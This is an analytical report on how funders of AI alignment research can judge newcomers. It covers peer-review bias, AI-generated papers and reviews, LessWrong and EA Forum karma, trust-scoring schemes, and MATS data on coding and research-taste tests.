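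If a reviewer had a 50% chance of recommending a paper without seeing the names, these multipliers would raise the chance to 62% for a famous author, 61% for a top university and 68% for a top company. Reviewers who could see the names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers, and favoured those from top institutions when choosing.

These estimates may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues used double-blind reviewers' scores to adjust for paper quality, but those scores are noisy. If famous authors tend to write better papers, the adjustment will miss some of that extra quality, which will then look like bias. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that under conditions like these, the test can report bias where none exists. Still, Huber and colleagues found a large effect when they changed only the name on a single finance manuscript, so it is believable that reviewers favor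 famous authors.

WSDM switched to double-blind review in 2018, and NeurIPS also hides authors' names. This should weaken the advantage of well-known groups, although their papers are easy to recognise and authors often post papers publicly before review. Blind review can't remove the advantages that come before submission. A student in a famous laboratory gets computing time, experienced co-authors and someone who knows what reviewers like. The paper may be better as a result, but part of the difference reflects where the student was working.

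### What AI-written papers do to the signal

A publication used to be informative largely because it took a lot of work to produce, and AI has reduced that work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Authors who started using language models to write produced between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the software that detected AI use makes mistakes.

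The same study found that good prose had become a misleading sign of a paper's quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to authors' pedigree and institutions instead. Publications would then reflect authors' visibility more than they do now.

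In 2024, language models mostly helped researchers write papers. Coding agents can now run the experiments as well. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that one autonomous system produced a paper whose review scores exceeded the average acceptance threshold of a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. A workshop paper, often a newcomer's first publication, is therefore no longer good evidence that its author can do research unaided.

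The best figures from within alignment come from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the part of interpretability that tries to explain a network's internal computations. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, the workshop's chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), report that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%. Solo papers used to avoid the problem of dividing credit, since the author must have done all the work. But the workshop's solo papers contained more AI-generated text than average.

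Acceptance at the workshop was still informative. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate, and in more than 90% of the papers the workshop selected as highlights, the detector flagged less than a quarter of the text. But the detector measures only writing style, so a paper in the author's own words could still rest on experiments that an agent designed. The detector also flagged the full text of 17% of the 2026 reviews. On 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher than the human ones. If more reviewers delegate their work to AI, acceptance will probably become less informative.

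Some authors can't explain what they have submitted. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, picked ten papers he was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk to him. He spoke to authors from seven of the papers. Three papers had solo authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. Another three had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details, and Shah got full answers about only one paper. Because he chose only papers heading for rejection, these proportions shouldn't be applied to published work. But the share of submissions that TMLR rejects without review has risen from about 6% in 2023 to about 53%.

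Shah and three colleagues have since built a test that generates questions from a researcher's own paper, such as why they made a design choice that the paper doesn't justify and when the method would fail. They gave it to 31 researchers, once on their own paper and once on an unfamiliar one, and the scores distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.90. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper in full beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. The test misjudges at least a fifth of cases, and participants complained about rigid marking and about questions on parts that a co-author had handled. It is too unreliable to decide a grant, but a grantmaker could ask similar questions in a ten-minute call. Good answers would show that the applicant understands the work, but not that they chose the problem.

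AI may also affect which problems people choose. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use was associated with more publications and citations, but with narrower topics and less follow-on work. If that pattern holds for newcomers to alignment, the applicants with the most impressive publication lists may increasingly be those working on questions that many others already study.

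A missing publication may also become less informative. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models the value of a journal's approval as the difference in quality between approved papers and the rest. When overloaded journals reject good papers without reading them, the quality of unapproved papers rises and the difference shrinks. A funder who skips an applicant's preprint because no conference has accepted it will then miss more good work.

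### Evidence from other sciences

Ayoubi and colleagues studied how evaluators used publications in the Sloan Research Fellowships, which support promising assistant professors in North America. They examined 2,494 proposals from 2015 to 2019, of which 16% succeeded. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to measure how closely each proposal resembled the applicant's earlier papers (coherence) and articles in *Nature* and *Science* (alignment with topics of general interest).

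In the life sciences and chemistry, coherent proposals were 6.6 percentage points more likely to succeed, and proposals on topics of general interest were 10 points more likely. Both advantages shrank if the matching papers were several years old. In physics, neither made a clear difference, and Ayoubi and colleagues conclude that evaluators there relied more on counts of papers and citations. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than this suggests, because ten extra papers were associated with an increase in the chance of success of about 0.8 points in physics and 0.6 in the other fields, a gap that could easily be luck. If the contrast is real, it is strange, because the physicists' papers had about twice as many authors on average, which made them worse evidence about any individual.

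The study measures who won, not who went on to do good research, so it can't show that coherence deserves a reward. A committee might reasonably see a coherent plan as a sign that the applicant can carry it out. In alignment, though, favoring proposals that resemble an applicant's past work would count against most newcomers. A chemist who wants to study deception in language models has no earlier paper that resembles the proposal, and may have changed fields because of unusually good judgment about which problems matter. The Sloan applicants also had 27.6 papers on average, so their past work was much stronger evidence about them than one paper is about someone seeking a first grant.

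In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 graduates of American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to become researchers. They tested whether college grades, admission test scores and other application data predicted who later worked in research-oriented settings and what share of their time graduates spent on research. The application data did not usefully predict either outcome, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores.

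Brass and colleagues also had the papers that 255 graduates of two programmes published during their PhDs. Adding the number of papers, the number of first-author papers and the standing of the journals did not help predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace. Admissions data didn't predict the publications either, and Brass and colleagues suggest that a student's choice of mentor and project probably matters more.

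The result is a reason not to assume that early papers predict a career, but the evidence is limited. Everyone in the data had already passed a demanding selection, so range restriction could hide a real relationship, and 255 people are too few to rule out a modest one. The outcome is also crude because it counts university researchers as successes and people who leave for private practice as failures, regardless of how important their work was.

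### Judges from outside the field

Funders who relied on papers would overlook two groups in particular. One is people who do conceptual work, such as arguing that a class of safety techniques can't work or clarifying what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether a submission was complete or "merely a position paper". NeurIPS now has a separate track for position papers, but it receives a lot of AI-generated text. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that a detector flagged every section of text in 28% of submissions, and that the chairs rejected 18% of all submissions without review for breaking the track's rules on AI writing. A human author can still publish a good argument there, but a funder would have to read the paper to know that the argument was good.

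The other group is newcomers from other fields. An able physicist may have ten papers but none in machine learning. Such applicants already score lower on MATS's composite, and a funder who also looks for machine learning papers would count the same disadvantage twice.

The main argument for still using papers is that most peer reviewers are outsiders. An alignment funder hears many opinions from a small group of people who know one another, possibly including the applicant's mentor. NeurIPS reviewers usually don't know the applicant, gain nothing from the grant and may never have heard of the mentor. They can catch a missing comparison or an inflated claim that friendly colleagues let pass.

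These outsiders also agreed with one another more than safety researchers did about proposals. The scores of the two 2014 committees had a correlation of 0.55, which implies that they would put a random pair of papers in the same order about 69% of the time. In Baig and colleagues' study, the figure for two safety researchers working alone was 53%. The comparison favors the conference because each committee pooled several reviewers and judged finished papers with results. But applicants with publications can offer finished papers, and these seem easier to judge than proposals.

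Outside review is less independent of an applicant's circle than it appears, because the circle often determines who gets onto a good project. The reviewers also work far from alignment, so they have little basis for judging whether a result matters for safety. A funder can reasonably treat an acceptance as settling most doubts about technical competence, and use the time saved to examine the applicant's choices within the paper. Even when a supervisor picked the topic, a first author usually decided which explanations to test and when to stop. The funder can ask the applicant which experiment would have changed the paper's conclusion, then check whether the paper includes it.

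## Forum reputation and visible involvement in the field

A lot of conceptual alignment research never goes to a conference. Researchers post it instead on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers run by the same team; or on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. A newcomer can build a record on these sites within months, without a supervisor or a computing budget. Some grantmakers read and write on the same sites, so they may already know an applicant's name.

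### How a post earns its score

LessWrong readers can vote a post or comment up or down, which raises or lowers its karma. The site asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A user's karma is the total from everything they have written, so it grows with volume as well as quality. A critic complained in *What I expected from this site* that people can game it fairly easily by writing lots of comments and articles.

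Votes count for more when the voter has more karma. In the table that jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors maintain, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 2 points at 10 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same weights. This is meant to give more influence to people who have earned the community's trust, but it also lets a few dozen established users largely determine a post's score.

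A karma score combines votes cast for many reasons. *Improving on the Karma System* points out that a highly upvoted post may be informative or funny, or may simply repeat what its readers already believe, and that a post that divides readers can end up with the same score as one nobody cared about. On the EA Forum and LessWrong, readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and these votes don't affect karma.

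Posts with more karma stay on the front page longer, so more readers see them and can vote for them. LessWrong's moderators also feature about three posts a week as "curated". In January 2025 they were emailing these posts to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened the email.

The Alignment Forum is much more selective than LessWrong about who may post. In 2021, the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put its membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Everyone else can submit work for review, or post on LessWrong and hope that someone promotes it. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, because the team usually waits until several members are excited about a person's work. Anything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears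 on LessWrong, but the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that the two sites keep separate karma scores.

Membership in the Alignment Forum has sometimes depended on knowing an existing member. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* includes an account from a PhD student in interpretability who applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing until a colleague who was already a member contacted a moderator. The forum has since made it easier for non-members to submit work, so this may happen less often now.

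### The text, the score and the name

A grantmaker who looks up an applicant on LessWrong will find posts and their scores, and may also recognise the name. Only the posts show how the applicant thinks about which problems matter.

Suppose two people publish equally good posts, each arguing that a popular method of monitoring AI systems will fail for a reason nobody has studied. One author is well known, and ten readers with at least 10,000 karma each give the post a strong upvote, which adds at least 90 points. The other author is new, and ten readers with about 50 karma each do the same, which adds 20 points. The first post then stays on the front page longer and collects more votes. A few months later, a grantmaker might find the first post with 200 points and the second with 30, although they are equally good evidence of problem choice. If the grantmaker also recognizes the first author's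 name, they may read that post more charitably, as reviewers did when a finance paper carried a Nobel laureate's name.

People with short records have had little time to become known for choosing good problems, so if their names are familiar, it is more likely because they post often, attend events or work somewhere prominent.

Reputation may matter less on forums than this example suggests. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that the comment with the most karma in a Reddit discussion rarely came from the participant with the best record of earlier comments. But most Reddit users are anonymous, whereas many alignment researchers post under their own names and know one another. The finding also doesn't rule out a large advantage for the participant with the best record. In a discussion with 50 participants, someone who wrote the top comment 10% of the time would be doing five times better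 than chance.

### Whether early votes sway later ones

A post's first few votes may influence the rest. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave some new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. They chose the comments at random because good comments would attract both early and late upvotes even if the score influenced nobody, as Taylor explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013).

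MIT News reported that the extra upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. That is a relative increase, so an upvote rate of 5% would rise to about 6.6%. These comments ended with an average rating 25% higher than the untouched ones and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The extra downvote attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

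Taylor and his colleagues also checked whether the extra vote had merely attracted a different kind of reader. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least some readers had changed their opinions.

A similar experiment on Reddit produced different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments, then recorded the scores four days later. On average, an upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but had no clear effect on those of comments. A downvote lowered scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments, with no sign of the correction that the earlier study found. These averages are uncertain because a few very popular items account for much of the total. Reddit also shows higher-scoring posts to more people, so part of the effect may come from extra readers rather than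 changed opinions.

Neither experiment took place on an alignment forum, and the effect may vary by subject. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or information technology. Alignment posts resemble the technology discussions in subject matter, but readers usually can't check whether a post has identified an important problem, so they may be more likely to follow the crowd. Gwern ran an informal experiment on LessWrong to see whether the first comment on a post affected its karma. The estimated effect was fairly large, but the data violated the assumptions of the statistical test, so there may have been no effect.

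Herding after a single vote can't explain most of the differences between posts. A post that would have received 60 points might end up with 67 or 75, but not 200. But the first votes on LessWrong can count for much more, since one strong vote from an established user is worth 9 points or more.

In an experiment with an artificial music market, researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. When listeners could see what others had chosen, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible, according to Haldar in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*. If forum posts behave similarly, a funder can learn something from a very high or very low score, but little from whether a post got 40 points or 90.

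### Karma and later judgment

In LessWrong's annual review, users nominate, discuss and vote on posts that are at least a year old. The review is meant to identify posts that remained valuable after the initial hype had faded and readers had had time to find flaws. The review of posts from 2024 started with 4,826 posts, of which users nominated 671. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 363 people voted and 50 posts made the final list.

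The best comparison with karma comes from the first review, which covered 2018. In the discussion under *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the karma of 75 nominated posts and their review votes. Without one post that voters had apparently punished because of its author, the correlation was 0.425. At 0.425, karma and review votes would put a random pair of nominated posts in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.60.

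The relationship also seemed to weaken above about 150 karma. One reader took this as weak evidence that very popular posts attract votes because they are popular. It may also have weakened because users had to cast every vote at full strength before June 2018.

The correlation would probably be higher among all posts, because users rarely nominate posts they thought poor or never noticed. But the review isn't an independent check on karma. People are more likely to have read high-karma posts, and some of the review's voters had probably upvoted the same posts a year earlier. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. Later reviews have let more people vote, but the 2024 review still gave more weight to users with more karma.

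Voters in one review gave a post −140 points. One person who helped design the review thought the post's ideas were basically right, though not good enough for the final list, and doubted that voters would have scored it so low if they hadn't known who wrote it. They also worried more generally that voters had ranked posts partly by prestige, which would be harder to notice when it helped an author.

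High karma doesn't guarantee that a post will last. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, so at most 14% of them could have made the review's final list of 50. The piece recommends betting against fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes, obituaries and announcements, which readers upvote for reasons unrelated to research quality. It also predicts that a list of 45 interpretability project ideas won't make the final 50, although it calls the list good for the right reader. So a post can show good problem choice and still be too specialised to do well in the review.

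Evidence from the EA Forum is similar. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared posts' karma rankings with their rankings in the Decade Review, a retrospective vote, and found a correlation of 0.47. More than half of the review's top 150 entries were missing from the top 371 posts by karma, and Young gave them all a karma rank of 1,000, so the correlation is only a rough estimate. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* reports a correlation of 0.4 between karma and estimated impact, but it covers only eight prize-winning posts, so a correlation that large could easily be chance.

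Karma therefore seems moderately related to what the same communities value later. This makes it useful for deciding which of an applicant's posts to read first. It is much weaker evidence of how well the applicant chooses alignment problems, since most of the voters are not alignment researchers and only 20 of the posts in LessWrong's first review were about AI.

### Visible involvement among MATS applicants

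The MATS analysis includes three measures of how involved applicants were in AI safety and how closely they shared the field's views, but it doesn't measure karma or forum reputation. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the three measures with whether at least one stream ranked the applicant in summer 2026. The last column covers the 791 empirical-track applicants whom the streams could see, although only 470 of them had a usable figure for years of involvement.

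| Signal | Applicants | AUC | 95% confidence interval | AUC among those the streams saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI safety activities | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501 to 0.547 | 0.518 |
| Years of involvement | 1,235 | 0.597 | 0.549 to 0.646 | 0.573 |
| Agreement with a reference ordering of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607 to 0.688 | 0.612 |

The number of activities barely predicted who would be ranked, partly because the measure is so crude. MATS counted how many categories, such as courses and research programmes, an applicant ticked on the form. Someone who had taken one introductory course would get the same count as someone who had spent a year in one research programme. The result is a good reason not to judge applicants by the number of activities on their CV, but it doesn't show that experience in the field is worthless.

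Years of involvement did slightly better than the risk ordering, but their confidence intervals overlap considerably, and MATS calls both signals weak. Among applicants the streams saw, years of involvement predicted ranking about as well as having a referee at an AI safety organisation. Two years of involvement could mean full-time research or a monthly reading group, so a more precise question might produce a stronger signal.

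For the third measure, applicants ordered a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each ordering from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth of scores, 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% in the next three fifths, and 15.1% in the highest. Because the rate rose at every step, the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but streams still left about 85% of the highest fifth unranked.

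MATS concludes that the score had most of its effect before applications reached the streams. The figures support this only weakly, because the AUC fell only from 0.646 to 0.612 among the applicants the streams saw, and so small a drop could be chance. The streams themselves seem to have favoured people whose views matched the reference ordering.

### Judgment or agreement

MATS designed the risk question to check whether applicants want to work on AI safety for the right reasons. It might also test problem choice if the reference ordering of risks is right, since a person who knows which risks matter most should be better at choosing what to study. However, nobody has a verified ordering to check it against.

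A very low score is probably informative. The lowest fifth averaged 40.5, and some of these applicants may have known little about the field or answered carelessly. Such applicants would likely choose problems that others had already solved or had good reasons to ignore.

High scores are harder to interpret. An applicant who has read the standard introductory material and repeats its priorities without much thought might score 95. Another applicant, who has spent months on a risk that most researchers dismiss, has found a good argument that those researchers are wrong, and ranks that risk first, might score 58, about the average for the second-lowest fifth. The second applicant has shown more independent judgment but belongs to a group that streams ranked only about a third as often.

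The people who rank applicants probably share many of the opinions in the reference ordering. The score would then predict their rankings even if it measured only agreement with those opinions. MATS could learn more by checking whether the score predicts how independent reviewers rate the questions fellows later choose. Until then, it is reasonable to look more closely at an applicant with a very low score, but not to treat 95 as evidence of better taste than 80.

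MATS recommends keeping the question because it takes little effort to use and is effective. It may not stay effective for long, since applicants who know the ordering matters can ask an AI model which answer the field would consider correct. Applicants would find it harder to prepare for a follow-up question about where they disagree with most alignment researchers on which risks matter, and what would change their minds.

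### The case for reading what applicants write

No other signal in this field is quite as open to newcomers as forum writing. Anyone can post on LessWrong or the EA Forum, although moderators check each new user's first post. A self-taught programmer can publish an argument there and receive serious objections within a day, but might need years to get a reference from a well-known researcher.

Forum posts contain reasoning that conference papers often leave out. A paper may have two sentences on why its question matters, while a forum author can take 2,000 words to explain why one problem deserves attention and three others don't. Posts are dated, so a funder can see whether the applicant took up a problem before it became popular. When an author writes "I no longer think this is worth pursuing," the post records a decision to drop a line of work, which a publication list wouldn't show.

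A funder can also see from the comments whether the applicant understood the best objection and changed the plan, or just defended the original idea. The funder can judge the argument directly, so it doesn't matter much if the post received only 12 points.

Forum records favour people who have the time and confidence to write in public. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that LessWrong's reputation for harshness puts off some good contributors, and researchers at companies may not be free to discuss their work. An applicant with no posts may still have excellent judgment, and a funder can instead ask them for two pages of the kind of reasoning a post would contain.

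AI systems can now write a plausible post about which problems matter, so a post is also less certain to reflect the applicant's own thinking. Under a 2026 policy, LessWrong requires authors to put text that an AI system wrote or substantially edited in marked blocks. The moderators want readers to be able to treat everything else as the author's own testimony, and they use automated detection to help enforce the rule. Since July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) has been testing automatic labels based on a similar detector.

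These checks catch only some kinds of AI use. When LessWrong announced its policy, Neel Nanda said he often dictates a rough draft, has an AI system turn it into prose and then edits the result. A moderator replied that the detector had scored four of these posts at zero and that they were fine under the policy. This seems reasonable, since Nanda stands behind the content. But an applicant who took the main idea from an AI system and wrote it up personally, which LessWrong's policy explicitly allows, would also pass, so a funder who wants to know where an idea came from will have to ask.

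### Asking researchers whom they trust

Some people want to replace karma with explicit ratings of whose judgment to trust. In *Karma Police*, Young suggests letting readers choose whose votes they see, or ranking posts by the votes of about 50 selected accounts. Lightcone Commons already does something similar for grants by letting funders rank evaluators.

In a public discussion about how to choose three to six alignment researchers to fund for two years, one participant worried that a vote on the Alignment Forum would become a popularity contest. They suggested inviting researchers to answer two questions about one another. The first is how likely someone is to have good taste if the researcher being rated vouches for them. The second is how much that researcher's agenda would change the chance of a catastrophe by 2200.

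An algorithm called EigenTrust would then combine the answers to the first question, giving more weight to raters whom others trust. In its standard form, it solves this equation for everyone at once:

*t*ⱼ = *a* × *p*ⱼ + (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *t*ᵢ × *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is person *j*'s trust score, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s trust that *i* places in *j*. The organisers choose *p*ⱼ, person *j*'s starting trust, and *a*, the weight given to starting trust.

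Suppose *a* is 0.2 and the organisers split the starting trust equally between two established researchers, Ana and Ben. Ana places half of her trust in Ben and half in a newcomer. Ben places all of his in Ana, and the newcomer places all of theirs in Ben. The scores are 0.42 for Ana, 0.41 for Ben and 0.17 for the newcomer, who gets a substantial score from one endorsement. But if Ana had never met the newcomer, and the only endorsement came from a stranger whom nobody else trusted, the newcomer's score would be zero.

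This system has advantages over karma. Raters answer a question about taste, and their influence depends on whether others trust their judgment of people, not on how many popular posts they have written. A funder could also start the calculation from different groups of researchers to see whether only one group supports an applicant. The participant who proposed the system has built a demo.

The system would still reward applicants for meeting the right people, and it could make one influential researcher's mistake count many times over. Public ratings might also discourage honest criticism, although the proposal would let raters keep their answers private. Another participant suggested basing the initial ratings on people's past upvotes on the Alignment Forum, which would save time but bring back many of karma's problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether such trust scores predict good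 problem choice. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed so little about proposals that their ratings of one another might be just as noisy.

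## Timed tests of coding and research judgment

A timed test sets every applicant the same task, so an evaluator can compare their answers directly, which is much harder to do with one applicant's reference and another's conference paper. The evaluator can also mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Someone who has never met an alignment researcher can score as well as a famous professor's student, so test scores should depend less on social visibility than the other signals funders use. Connections may still help a little, for example if a friend who took the test last year explains what the markers want.

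Anonymous marking makes a test fairer to unknown applicants, but it doesn't make the test useful. An anonymously marked spelling test, for example, would be just as fair to them without measuring their research taste.

### What research on hiring suggests

Psychologists usually judge a selection method by how well it predicts supervisors' ratings of job performance. A widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter reported the highest correlation, 0.54, for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that such summaries had corrected far too heavily for range restriction.

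The large corrections came from studies of applicants, where employers had often used the test to decide whom to hire. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had chosen in some other way. Hiring people another way usually narrows the spread of test scores only slightly. For example, if test scores correlate at 0.5 with the measure the employer used, and the employer hires a fifth of applicants, the spread among employees is still about 90% of the spread among applicants.

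*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The correlation should exceed the value in the last column of this table in nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
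| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. At a correlation of 0.42, a structured interview would rank a random pair of candidates correctly about 64% of the time, compared with about 61% for a work sample and about 56% for an ordinary unstructured conversation. A later analysis, limited to studies from this century, found a lower correlation of 0.23 for ability tests.

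Bobko, Roth and colleagues dispute the new ranking in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025). They object that it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones and mixes methods, such as interviews, with traits, such as cognitive ability. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025), Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply that most of these objections are unrelated to the principle their critics named. The argument is still going on, but it matters more to employers who use ability tests than to research funders, because structured interviews and work samples do fairly well in both the old and the new figures.

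A bigger concern for funders is how far these results apply to research. Supervisors rate overall performance in a job, usually one where other people decide what needs doing, so their ratings may reveal little about how well someone would choose a research problem. Sackett and colleagues also point out that work samples suit people who already have the skills for the job. A physicist who wants six months to learn machine learning could do badly on a machine learning task and still be worth funding.

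The same article distinguishes maximum performance from typical performance. Soldiers who repair a radio while an observer checks off each step will probably try as hard as they can, but their work over a year also depends on how much effort they usually make. A timed test measures something close to maximum performance. A funder paying for six months of unsupervised work needs to know how the applicant will typically perform during that time.

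### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

CodeSignal is a company that sells standardised coding tests. MATS used the same CodeSignal test for three cohorts, so it could compare applicants' scores with who got in and with how mentors later rated the fellows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives these results:

| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with evaluations | Rank correlation with mentor evaluation |
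|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The scores predicted admission fairly well in every cohort but never clearly predicted performance. Reviewers probably saw the scores, which would explain much of the link with admission. MATS also gave a zero to anyone caught cheating. Reviewers were unlikely to admit those people, so including them probably raised the AUCs for admission.

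Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between test scores and mentor evaluations is about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to 0.06). A strong positive correlation among the fellows is therefore very unlikely. But a funder choosing among applicants needs to know the correlation among all applicants, which could be higher.

Range restriction alone can't make much difference here. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues note that the restriction can be severe when a test is part of how an employer selects. A test that is one of three equally weighted measures, with typical correlations between them, would correlate 0.71 with the total. The AUCs suggest that CodeSignal mattered less than that. If MATS admitted the top tenth of applicants on some overall judgment, the AUCs imply a correlation of about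 0.37 to 0.53 between that judgment and the coding score. The spread of scores among fellows would then be 88% to 94% of the spread among applicants, too little narrowing to hide a strong relationship.

Admission on a mix of strengths could hide more of the benefit of coding skill, because fellows admitted with mediocre coding scores will tend to have other strengths, such as impressive earlier research. If those strengths also help fellows do well, they will offset that benefit.

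The size of this effect depends on how well the whole admission decision predicts performance. Suppose the decision has a correlation of 0.4 with performance, about the same as a structured interview in the hiring research, and 0.45 with the coding score. Admitting the top tenth would then reduce a correlation of 0.15 between coding score and performance among all applicants to zero among the fellows. On these assumptions, the pooled result of −0.09 would correspond to about 0.07 among all applicants, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.2.

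The mentors' separate ratings partly support this explanation. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33) and AI safety knowledge (−0.18 and −0.33). This could be because MATS admitted some excellent coders who were less engaged with AI safety. But in cohort 9.0 the correlations were only −0.14 and 0.05, even though the coding score predicted admission best in that cohort. Another possibility is that strong programmers are less involved in AI safety in general. MATS could check this by comparing coding scores with involvement among all applicants.

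The simplest explanation is that coding isn't what holds most fellows back. Coding skill should help most with carrying out research, but the correlations with mentors' ratings of research execution were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. Even a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants would be low for a skill that many fellows use every day. Most applicants who reach a programme like MATS can probably code well enough, so their progress may depend more on which experiments they run.

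Mentor evaluations are too rough to settle whether good coders choose better or worse problems. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of scores in each of these cohorts spanned 1.2 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. With scores this close, small differences in mentors' generosity can hide real differences between fellows. The evaluations also don't measure problem choice separately.

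For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS switched to a custom version of the coding test. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the custom test had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting which applicants seen by streams would be ranked. Adding it to the composite score raised the AUC by only 0.01, which could easily be due to chance.

MATS also let through to the streams 14 applicants who had missed the usual cut but had top coding scores. Streams ranked 5 of them, compared with none of the 14 people who had the lowest composites among those advanced normally. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the coding route "added clear value", but the comparison is unfair because the 14 coders had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone the streams saw, while the other 14 averaged 0.06. Streams ranked 19% of all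 the applicants they saw, so 5 out of 14 (36%) is a good result, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 61%.

In its May 2026 summary, MATS recommended dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight. That is reasonable for ranking people who can already code, especially since the test takes up applicants' time. A funder might still use a short coding test to identify people who can't yet run an experiment, because MATS admitted too few of them to learn how they perform.

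### The research-taste test

MATS's other main test in summer 2026 came much closer to measuring what funders want to know. Applicants worked through a scenario involving nanobots and evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Many empirical-track streams chose to use the test, and 393 of the 791 applicants those streams could see took it. MATS sorted those who took it into four tiers, with a separate group for people flagged for misusing AI tools.

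| Result | Takers | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The score had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting who would be ranked (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). Among the same people, the composite score had an AUC of 0.624. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.67, although the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero.

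Noise in the taste test scores seems unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. If both parts measure the same thing, the standard formula for combining them gives the full test a reliability of about 0.78. The test therefore measures something fairly consistently, which could be research judgment, clear writing, general reasoning ability or undetected help from an AI system.

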